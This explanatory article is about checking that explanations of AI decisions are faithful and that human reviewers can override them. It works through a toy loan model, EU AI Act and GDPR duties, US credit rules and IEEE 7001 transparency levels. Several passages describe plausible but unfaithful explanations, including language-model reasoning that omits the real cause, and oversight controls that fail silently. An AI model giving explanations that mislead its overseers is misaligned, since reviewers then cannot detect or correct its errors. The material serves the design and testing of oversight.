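# Checking that explanations of AI decisions are accurate and that people can override them

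## What has to be checked before a person can be said to control an AI decision

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person supervises the system and has the authority to change what it does or what happens as a result of its output. For example, a woman applies for a loan, and a model computes a risk score from her file. The score is above the bank's limit, so the system marks the application as refused, and other software lists reasons for the refusal. A reviewer at the bank reads the list and may overrule the model. Most people would say that a human controls this decision. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires human oversight for credit scoring and other high-risk uses.

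The claim that a person controls an AI decision can be partly true. For example, a bank may have good evidence that its reviewers can override the AI's decisions but no evidence that they would know when to do so.

### The loan model

A model with three yes/no inputs is small enough to check by hand. M is 1 if the applicant has missed payments and 0 if not. D is 1 for high debt, and E is 1 for short employment, meaning that she started her present job recently. The formula is:

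risk = 0.10 + 0.30M + 0.10D + 0.05E + 0.25MD

The bank refuses at a risk of 0.50 or more. The product MD is 1 only for someone with both missed payments and high debt, so the two together add 0.65 to the risk, although alone they would add 0.30 and 0.10. There are eight possible applicants:

| Missed payments (M) | High debt (D) | Short employment (E) | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.10 | approve |
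| no | no | yes | 0.15 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 0.20 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 0.25 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 0.40 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 0.45 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 0.75 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.80 | refuse |

The woman in the example has all three problems and scores 0.80. (The coefficients come from no real bank.)

### Five claims in one

"A human is in control of this decision" bundles together five claims:

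1. The explanation matches the model.
2. The reviewer understands the explanation.
3. The reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones.
4. An override takes effect.
5. The reviewer uses the override when she has seen that it is needed.

Any one of the five claims can fail while the other four hold. Suppose the software wrongly names short employment as the reason for a refusal. The reviewer understands the stated reason. She is an experienced lender who reads the bank statements herself, catches the bad refusals, and overrules them with a button that works. Only the first claim is false, but that still harms the applicant, who stays in her job for two years, applies again, and scores 0.75.

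Suppose the software instead prints the whole formula, including the product term, for a reviewer who never learned to read formulas. Nothing on the screen is false, but the explanation doesn't help her find bad refusals, which she still finds in the bank statements. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC warn in TS 6254 (2025), their joint technical specification on explainability, that people who do not know a system may be unable to understand an account of its inner workings.

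The third claim is the easiest to overlook because it seems to follow from the first two. Suppose the missed payments belong to another customer with the same name. "Missed payments and high debt" is still an accurate explanation of why the model refused the application, and the reviewer may understand the model well enough to predict its output for any file. But the refusal is wrong, because the correct score for this applicant is 0.25. The error is in the data, so an explanation of the model does not reveal it.

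For the fourth, suppose the reviewer presses "approve" and the screen shows an approval, but an overnight job copies the model's refusal back into the loan system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues call such controls pseudo-options in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Their examples include stop buttons that malfunction and workplaces that by default ignore what the person does. Strictly, an override replaces the system's decision with another, a reversal undoes a decision that has already taken effect, and a stop halts the system. A bank can have one of these without the others. Engineers call a system controllable if an outside agent can intervene in its operation, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 is a specification for this property.

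Finally, even if everything else works, the reviewer may let stand a refusal she knows is wrong, perhaps because each override requires her to write a report. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize, but did not measure, that people in this position may avoid an override if they expect to have no good explanation for it. The fifth claim covers only reviewers who notice the error. If a reviewer misses it, the third claim has failed instead. The distinction matters when a bank looks at its own records, because a low override rate could mean that the model is excellent, that reviewers cannot spot its errors, or that they spot the errors and let them stand.

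### Verification and validation

Verification checks that something meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that it serves its purpose in use. *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes both terms from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. It adds that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own needs. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also quotes the ISO 9000 definition of validation, which requires "objective evidence" about a specific intended use, so a vendor's assurance would not be enough.

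The first and fourth claims mainly need verification. A bank can specify that the decision must stay the same when inputs missing from the explanation change, then run the model to check. It can also specify that an override entered before the letter goes out must appear in the loan ledger, then enter one and check the ledger. Neither check requires watching a reviewer work. The second, third and fifth claims concern people doing a job, so they need validation with the bank's own reviewers, some files that contain known errors, and the usual time pressure.

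Verification is not completely separate from questions about purpose. A contract could require reviewers to catch eight out of ten planted errors, and checking whether they do would count as verification. But somebody chose that number, and whether it is good enough for lending is still a question about purpose.

The split also affects who can do the checking. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it. NIST observes that model developers know the model but are unlikely to know how others will use it, while end users know the context but lack the technical insight. A provider can therefore test whether an explanation matches the model, but it can hardly establish that a particular bank's staff catch errors. Neither company can check the override alone, because the button is part of the provider's system and the ledger behind it belongs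 to the deployer.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the temptation to use a checklist that covers only what is easy to check, such as whether there is a stop button or whether the overseer has had adequate training. Researchers could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. The paper acknowledges that such studies are expensive, need people trained in empirical methods, and may not carry over from one setting to another. Its authors would consider combining the two methods, using a study when the checklist gives no clear result. That seems reasonable for a small lender, provided that nobody treats the ticked box for training as evidence about the third claim.

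Standards writers have not very clearly separated computing an explanation from testing it with users. DTS 42119-3, a draft on verification and validation that went back to its committee in October 2025, lists computed explanations and "explainability testing with users" side by side as examples of evaluation methods (ISO/IEC, 2025). An organisation could therefore use a listed method without ever involving a user. The terms are also unsettled. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until 6 October 2026, NIST was still asking the public how to define verification and validation for AI.

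### Why a convincing explanation can be false

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers often confuse the two. Some papers call faithfulness "fidelity."

"Refused because of short employment" is a false explanation of this decision. Switching E off lowers the risk only from 0.80 to 0.75, which is still a refusal. Short employment did add 0.05 to the score, so a list that gave it as a minor contributor would be accurate. A reviewer could not tell from reading the explanation that it is false, because it is plausible: lenders do worry about people in new jobs.

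Some software makes this outcome likely. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator that developers train on explanations written by people. It learns to imitate those explanations, and its text may have nothing to do with how the model made its prediction. They then imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning. They think this may be the worst case of all. A judge given no explanation would at least know that she hadn't seen the model's reasoning.

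Evidence that reviewers do better with an explanation (the third claim) is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model (the first). Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights words in a text as the supposed basis for the model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they could take highlighted punctuation as a sign of a wrong output, even though every highlight is false by design. Asking people to rate explanations does not help either, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

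The official definition of an explanation allows the same confusion. ISO/IEC TS 6254 distinguishes between a rationale, which is what the system's decision actually rests on, and a justification, which would be sufficient for choosing that decision whether or not it played any part. An explanation can express either one. Suppose the bank's written policy allowed refusal for short employment alone, but the software refused an applicant for other reasons. If the software cited the policy, it would be giving a justification, which would still count as an explanation under the ISO/IEC definition. A bank that wants faithful explanations therefore has to specify that they be faithful.

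Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found, because an explanation simplifies the model, loses information, and so will differ from the model on some input. They prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and regions of the input. For a lender, this could mean that an explanation method is dependable for ordinary applicants but poor for unusual ones, who may well be the people who most need a reviewer.

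### The kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The obvious way to calculate this number is to switch the input off and measure how far the risk falls. This gives 0.55 for missed payments, 0.35 for high debt and 0.05 for short employment. These add up to 0.95, although the applicant's risk is only 0.70 above that of someone with none of the three problems. The extra 0.25 is the product term, which is counted twice because switching off either M or D removes it. If an attribution method's numbers are to add up to the total difference in risk, it needs a rule for dividing the product term between M and D. Two methods with different rules will give different numbers for the same refusal, even if the arithmetic is correct in both. SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods, are post hoc, meaning that they analyse a model after its training.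 SHAP averages an input's effect over the different orders in which the inputs could be added, and LIME fits a simple model to the real model's behaviour around the case in question.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Without high debt the applicant would have scored 0.45, and without missed payments 0.25, so either change would have got her the loan. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this by running it again with the changed input. The difficulty is choosing which change to report. She can pay down a debt but cannot undo a missed payment, so reporting only the debt is useful to her, but it hides the input with the larger effect from the reviewer. ISO/IEC openly accept that an explanation for an end user can pick out what she can control and favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings.

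An inherently interpretable model, such as the loan formula, needs no separate explanation because a person can read its decision process directly. ISO/IEC add that access to a model's structure is not enough, and that a structure with millions of parameters does not usually qualify. Some researchers prefer inherently interpretable models on principle, because there is no separate explanation software that could be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until it is tested. They cite attention, a component of language models whose weights researchers had read as explanations until later work cast doubt on that reading. A hasty reader can misread even the loan formula, because the coefficient of D is 0.10 but high debt adds 0.35 for an applicant with missed payments.

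A language model can write out its reasons in ordinary prose, either after its answer or before it. Reasons written before the answer are called a chain of thought. Reviewers will probably find prose the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the model generates it the same way as its other text, and nothing in that process forces it to match whatever determined the answer. There is somewhat more reason to trust a chain of thought than reasons written afterwards, because the model produces its answer using a context that already includes that text. Even so, a chain of thought may leave out the input that mattered. Reviewers can't judge from fluency whether an explanation is accurate, because fluency only affects how plausible it sounds.

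### What the reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues approach the problem from the person's side. They take the main objective of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
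- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out, which exhaustion or a job too dull for anyone to stay attentive would prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly.

Causal power corresponds to the fourth of the five claims, and epistemic access to the second and third. The fifth claim requires both self-control and fitting intentions. The first has no counterpart among the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues say only that explanations could arguably improve epistemic access, and an overseer who gets her knowledge elsewhere can satisfy all four conditions even if the explanation is false. Their account is about reducing risk and does not cover the bank's obligation to give the applicant a true reason.

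The account does identify a problem that the five claims miss. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His overrides take effect, and he may know exactly what he is doing. An auditor who counted overrides as a sign of active oversight would rate his oversight as good.

On their view, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome, though they warn against reading this as a legal test. If the overnight job erases every override, the reviewer is not responsible for the refusal, even if her name is on the letter. There is some evidence that people in this position notice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt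 less knowledgeable, than participants who had one. Reports of how people felt are weaker evidence than a measure of what they knew, but these suggest that taking away causal power may also do some harm to epistemic access. A bank should therefore be wary of testing its reviewers' judgement on a system where their overrides have no effect.

Intentions are the hardest of the four to engineer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and the psychology of work, concedes that designers may be unable to stop an overseer with bad intentions, and recommends making the job motivating and satisfying to encourage good ones. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, can undermine good intentions. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for overseers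 to turn their attention elsewhere, and a long run without bad consequences can make them careless.

They leave open how much of each condition is enough. A factory robot's overseer may have "sufficient" knowledge if they know where the stop button is, while a loan reviewer may need to know how the bank's records get mixed up. Oversight is a matter of degree on this account, so anyone testing it has to set the required level for each case.

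## Finding out what the law requires

The loan model falls under the EU AI Act because Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Putting a reviewer in charge of the model does not change this classification, because human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox draws this point from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) and its companion documents. The Act requires a high-risk system to have a reviewer, and the provider and the bank must then show that her oversight works.

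### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The provider can build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the system must enable reviewers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate." On this wording, a provider would break the law if the design gave a reviewer no fair chance of finding an error, but not merely because the reviewer missed one.

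AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, published a legally non-binding guideline that suggests measures for each ability. It came out of a pilot programme with companies and uses two running examples: a system that proposes aid payments to families and a smart insulin pump.

The reviewer must first be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies. At the bank, this would include knowing that the model cannot detect when a missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name.

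She must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. This wording is weak, because someone may be aware of the bias and still let every refusal stand. AESIA proposes something stronger, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the deployer analyses how people respond. In one example, the system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income. The official has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real wrong decision.

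Article 14 requires the system to enable the reviewer to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available. AESIA recommends that explanations move from the general to the particular, use language suited to the reader, and include counterfactuals. None of this guarantees a faithful explanation. A reviewer who reads 0.80 as "over the limit of 0.50, so refuse" has interpreted the output correctly, even if the accompanying software wrongly gives short employment as the reason for the score. A regulator might well accept the argument that nobody can properly interpret a score that comes with a false explanation, but Article 14 does not say so explicitly.

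The reviewer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Disregarding the score means deciding from the bank statements alone. A bank should check each of these options separately, because software that lets the reviewer override the output before the letter is sent may have no way to recall the letter.

For this ability, AESIA considers when the person steps in. With a "human in the loop," a person validates each action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop," the system acts and a person can reverse the action later. AESIA generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, since harm to a person's rights may be hard to undo. In both arrangements, the system should record the action it proposed or took and the person's final action. If an overnight job were reinstating loan refusals that staff had overturned, a bank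 would discover it by comparing the recorded final actions with its loan ledger.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to intervene in the system or halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. It is not obvious what a safe state is for a loan system. Stopping halfway through a batch might leave some applicants with a refusal letter but no entry in the ledger. A sensible definition might be that every undecided application waits for a person and the ledger matches the letters already sent. AESIA adds that the organisation may need a business continuity plan to restart the process.

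Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### What the provider and the deployer each owe

Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, the oversight measures, and how to collect and read the logs. The instructions must also cover, "where applicable," the system's technical capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. That qualifier seems to allow a system with no explanation function.

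Article 13 also requires the instructions to be "complete, correct and clear," which gives some help to a bank that wants faithful explanations. If a provider's manual says the listed reasons determined the score, and they did not, the manual is incorrect. This argument applies only to the manual, though. The article requires accuracy figures for the system but not for its explanations.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority," as well as support. Even a well-trained reviewer arguably lacks the authority if she needs her manager's signature for every approval. The bank must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend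 use. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system.

Under Article 26, a bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law is considered to have fulfilled its duty to monitor. It must still assign competent reviewers.

The deployer must also ensure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty does not clearly cover the mixed-up customer record, because missed payments are a relevant input and one misfiled record hardly makes the data unrepresentative. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires personal data to be accurate, so it is the better legal basis for correcting the record.

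The applicant herself has a right to an explanation under Article 86. It applies when a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that said only "the system assessed your payment history" would not meet this test, because it would not help the applicant find out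 if the system had used someone else's history.

### Evidence for each duty

The articles say little about proof. The table suggests evidence that would fit each duty.

| Duty | Who owes it | Evidence that would show it met |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer understands limits | Provider, through design and instructions | A list of known failure conditions, and reviewers' answers when asked about them |
| Reviewer stays aware of automation bias | Provider enables it, deployer trains | Reviewers' results on files with planted errors |
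| Reviewer interprets output | Provider | Reviewers' readings of sample outputs, scored against the right readings |
| Disregard, override, reverse | Provider builds the controls, deployer connects them | A trial of each operation, traced to the ledger and the letter |
| Stop in a safe state | Provider builds it, deployer rehearses it | A stop in the middle of a batch, with the state of every application afterwards |
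| Instructions (Article 13) | Provider | The instructions, and the test reports behind the accuracy figures |
| Competent reviewers (Article 26) | Deployer | Assessment results, written authority to overrule, workload records |
| Monitoring and logs (Article 26) | Deployer | Logs for at least six months, and records of incidents and suspensions |
| Explanation to the applicant (Article 86) | Deployer | Copies of the explanations, and tests of the stated reasons against the model |

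AESIA lists 32 items of documentation that could help demonstrate compliance, including manuals for the forced-error mode, a description of the system's level of autonomy and an account of how to interrupt it. All of them describe requirements, functions or procedures. AESIA recommends analysing how reviewers respond to the planted errors, but its list doesn't include a record of the results, so a company could assemble every item without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors. An article from the privacy association IAPP describes the deployer's task better, saying that the organisation has to show how people use, monitor and log each system, and how they escalate problems.

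### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. Articles 13, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, which covers uses such as credit scoring and public benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. This second group includes many diagnostic tools, because they are medical devices. The lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

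Under Article 111, as amended by the Omnibus, the Act applies to most high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. But a private bank that started using the loan model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

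The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but it did not change the starting date of Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. That date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, so read on its own, the right to an explanation already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed part. A bank could also point to Article 111, which refers to the whole Act and not just Chapter III. These objections are serious enough that an applicant refused a loan before December 2027 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

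The Omnibus also softened the training duty in Article 4. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they only have to take measures to support its development. Article 26's requirement for trained reviewers is separate and more specific, so a general course on AI would be poor evidence that a company had met it.

### The draft European standard

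CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting standards that turn the Act's requirements into technical ones. The draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. In December 2025 AESIA was still referring companies to Part 1 of the series for oversight, so CEN and CENELEC have since given the subject its own part. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the draft, it is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

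The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, begins with risk. It has headings for identifying risk scenarios, for the "reaction timeframe," and for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For the bank, a risk scenario might be that the model refuses someone because of another customer's record, and the reaction timeframe would be the time the reviewer has before the letter goes out. Another heading, "overload and conflict," matters in an office where one person reviews two hundred files a day.

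The draft standard sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A lender could sample last month's refusals, have the software flag applications that score close to the limit, or have somebody watch the decisions as they come in. Retrospective review resembles the human-on-the-loop arrangement that AESIA discourages for high-risk uses. The standard may still be compatible with AESIA's position if it reserves retrospective review for harms that the lender can undo.

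DIN lists separate headings for awareness and testing under automation bias. This goes beyond Article 14, which mentions only awareness. The draft's functional requirements also have separate headings for disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition". A provider following that structure would be unlikely to satisfy all four with a single button. The heading on interpretation covers training material and support for interpreting outputs. No heading refers to checking that an explanation is faithful to the model, although such a requirement could appear under a more general heading. The headings also don't show how strict the requirements are.

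DIN gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the German public enquiry and lists no outcome. Further steps remain before the standard has any special legal force. It becomes a harmonised standard if the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal. A provider that follows it is then presumed to conform with the corresponding requirements, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). An authority could still challenge the system, but it would start from the assumption that the provider had complied. Following the standard would remain voluntary, and a provider could prove compliance another way.

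Approval by the standards bodies does not by itself create this presumption. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal vote on EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, closed on 11 June 2026, but still lists the standard as "Not Harmonized." A bank also should not assume that a provider's presumption covers the bank's own duties under Article 26, since a standard aimed mainly at providers cannot establish that the bank's reviewers are competent.

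Because a cited standard has this effect, it matters who writes it and whether outsiders can see how it is written. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request that the Commission make this process more transparent. In Germany, even the draft standard costs at least €105.20.

### The GDPR and the two credit rulings

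Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

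The word "solely" gives companies an incentive to add a person to the process. In guidelines adopted before the GDPR took effect, European data protection authorities warned that a token gesture is not enough and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected another way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay, argued in effect that the lender makes the decision and the agency only supplies a number. The Court held that calculating the number is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender usually does not know how the agency reached the score.

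This covers a reviewer at the bank who sees an outside agency's score and almost always follows it. The score still falls under Article 22 even though her name is on the decision. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly," so a bank cannot calculate how many overrides would be enough. It also should not want its reviewers to overrule good decisions to look independent.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) concerned the explanation a person is owed after an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, since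 she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

For the woman with the loan, this suggests a short counterfactual explanation: without high debt, she would have got the loan. The words "actually applied" also come closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in Article 14, because an explanation that attributes the refusal to short employment describes a principle the model did not apply. This is probably why the GDPR will remain the more useful law for many applicants. A commentator writing for the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 is overshadowed by the GDPR right and is further limited to high-risk systems. One advantage of Article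 86 is that it does not require the decision to be solely automated.

### The British and American rules

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on which cases count. Solely automated decisions face fewer restrictions than in the EU. British law now generally permits them even when they have significant effects, provided that the company informs people, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and offers human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

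A British lender therefore has to consider what its reviewer contributes. A reviewer who opens the file, checks whose payments were missed and can change the result is involved in any ordinary sense, while one who clicks through refusals without reading them probably is not. Cases in between are harder. For example, the statutory wording does not settle whether a reviewer is meaningfully involved if she reads every file carefully but has agreed with the model every time for a year.

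In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. Under the rule's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A fully automated refusal with accurate reasons would satisfy this duty, because it does not require a human reviewer.

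The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, applied it to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot use as an excuse that its model is too complex to explain, and that a lender using post hoc explanations must be able to validate their accuracy. In 2023 it added that picking the nearest reason from the bureau's sample form is not enough if that was not the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm the current status of both circulars before citing them. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

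### What the laws leave undefined

None of these laws sets a minimum standard for how accurate an explanation must be or how often an override must succeed. The few numbers in the AI Act articles cover other requirements: two people must confirm a biometric match, and logs must be kept for six months. The articles don't specify what share of planted errors a reviewer should catch, how often an entered override must reach the ledger, or how quickly a stopped system must halt. Instead, the laws use the words "effectively," "correctly" and "meaningful."

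The American rule, Regulation B, is the strictest about true reasons. It requires the lender to give the principal reasons but doesn't prescribe how to divide an effect shared by two inputs, so the lender has to choose a method. If the lender splits the loan model's product term equally between missed payments and high debt, they contribute 0.425 and 0.225. If it assigns the whole term to debt, they contribute 0.30 and 0.35, and debt becomes the larger factor. The lender can name both reasons here, but in a model with hundreds of inputs, the choice of method could determine which reasons appear in the letter.

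Leaving the numbers out of legislation is defensible, because a tolerable failure rate for an insulin pump would make no sense for a loan, and Article 14 expressly ties oversight to risk and context. More detail may come from the standard, or from the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 26 that the Omnibus requires the Commission to write. Until then, the provider and the bank have to set their own thresholds, record their reasons, and be ready to defend them to an authority that may prefer different ones.

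## Writing testable requirements from the IEEE and ISO standards

If a bank sets its own thresholds, it first needs testable requirements. "The system shall be transparent" is not testable, because two careful testers could disagree about whether the loan system passes. "When the reviewer opens a refusal, the screen shall list the inputs that produced it" is better, because a tester can open a refusal and check the screen.

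Published standards can help with this translation. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, distinguish standards that set requirements from standards that offer guidelines. A product either meets a requirement or fails it, whereas a provider can follow guidelines only in part and still truthfully mention them in its marketing. Most of the documents on explanation and oversight offer guidelines.

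### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 is the main exception. It sets transparency requirements for autonomous systems, which include robots and software such as diagnosis tools and loan recommendation systems. The IEEE, an international association of engineers that publishes standards, approved it in December 2021 and offers it free through its GET program (IEEE, 2022). Alan Winfield, who chaired the standard's working group, describes the June 2020 draft in a paper with Booth and others, so a bank writing a contract should take the exact wording from the final version.

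The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form that means something to the person who receives it. Different people need different information, so the standard has five groups of stakeholders:

- end users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certifiers
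- investigators of incidents and accidents
- lawyers and expert witnesses

Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that designers can achieve). IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, a summary from the IEEE's standards association, gives the same five groups and five levels for the published version. Winfield and colleagues set out two of the scales in shortened form, as they apply to robots:

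| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
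| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also satisfy levels 1 to 3. A designer could provide users with the interactive guide without the ordinary manual, because the users' levels are not cumulative.

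For the public, level 1 requires that people are unlikely to mistake the system for anything but a machine, and that it identifies itself when an interaction starts. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects, since it may record bystanders. Certifiers begin with documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests, including the origin of the training data if the system learns. Lawyers need evidence about the company as well as the product: a certified quality management system at level 1, an ethical risk assessment at level 2, processes for ethical governance at level 3 and complete audit trails at level 4.

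A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a loan system with a decent manual and nothing else would comply. Winfield and colleagues warn that describing a system only as "compliant with P7001" would mislead people, and that the proper description gives its level for every group. A buyer should ask for the system's level for each of the five groups.

### A specification and an assessment

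The standard provides two procedures. A System Transparency Specification sets the levels that a planned system must reach, and a System Transparency Assessment records the levels that an existing system has reached. Winfield and colleagues give a worked example of each.

Their specification is for nextVac, a fictional maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell a model to hospitals and care homes. The company first visits such places and talks to the staff, the facilities managers and the cleaning contractors. It then chooses these levels:

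- *Users, levels 1 and 2.* Operators get a full manual and an interactive online guide. The company leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate.
- *Public, levels 1 and 2.* The robot is obviously a machine, shows where its sensors are, and comes with public information about what data it stores.
- *Certifiers, level 3.* They receive a description of the robot, an account of how the company validated it, and a simulation.
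- *Investigators, level 3.* The robot logs its high-level decisions. It need not log the reasons for them, because it has few behaviours and does not learn.
- *Lawyers, level 4.* The company already has certified quality management, ethical governance and audit trails, and will carry out an ethical risk assessment.

The specification feeds into the product design, which then goes through the risk assessment. The company repeats this cycle until the design is feasible and deals with the risks. The example is useful mainly because nextVac has to justify the levels it leaves out. A company that only listed what it planned to provide could omit the reasons from its log without anyone noticing that this was a choice.

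The example specification also names no logging standard, although level 3 for investigators requires a log that follows an existing one. Winfield and colleagues observe that robots in general did not yet have such a standard. Under the specification, the robot would record high-level decisions, but an assessor who read the level strictly would still have to fail it.

The assessment is for RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes, face recognition and a chatbot that runs over the internet. An earlier risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared for her, and that children and parents might trust it too much. It also found that nobody could properly investigate an accident without an event log, so the transparency assessment assumes that the designers have added one.

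RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2 for users through a manual for parents and an online visual guide for parents and children. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when somebody switches it on or wakes it. It reaches level 2 for each of the other groups, based on a toy safety certificate with supporting documents, the data log, and the ethical risk assessment. At level 2 the log records what the bear sensed and did but need not record its reasons, so an investigator might learn what the bear told a child without learning why.

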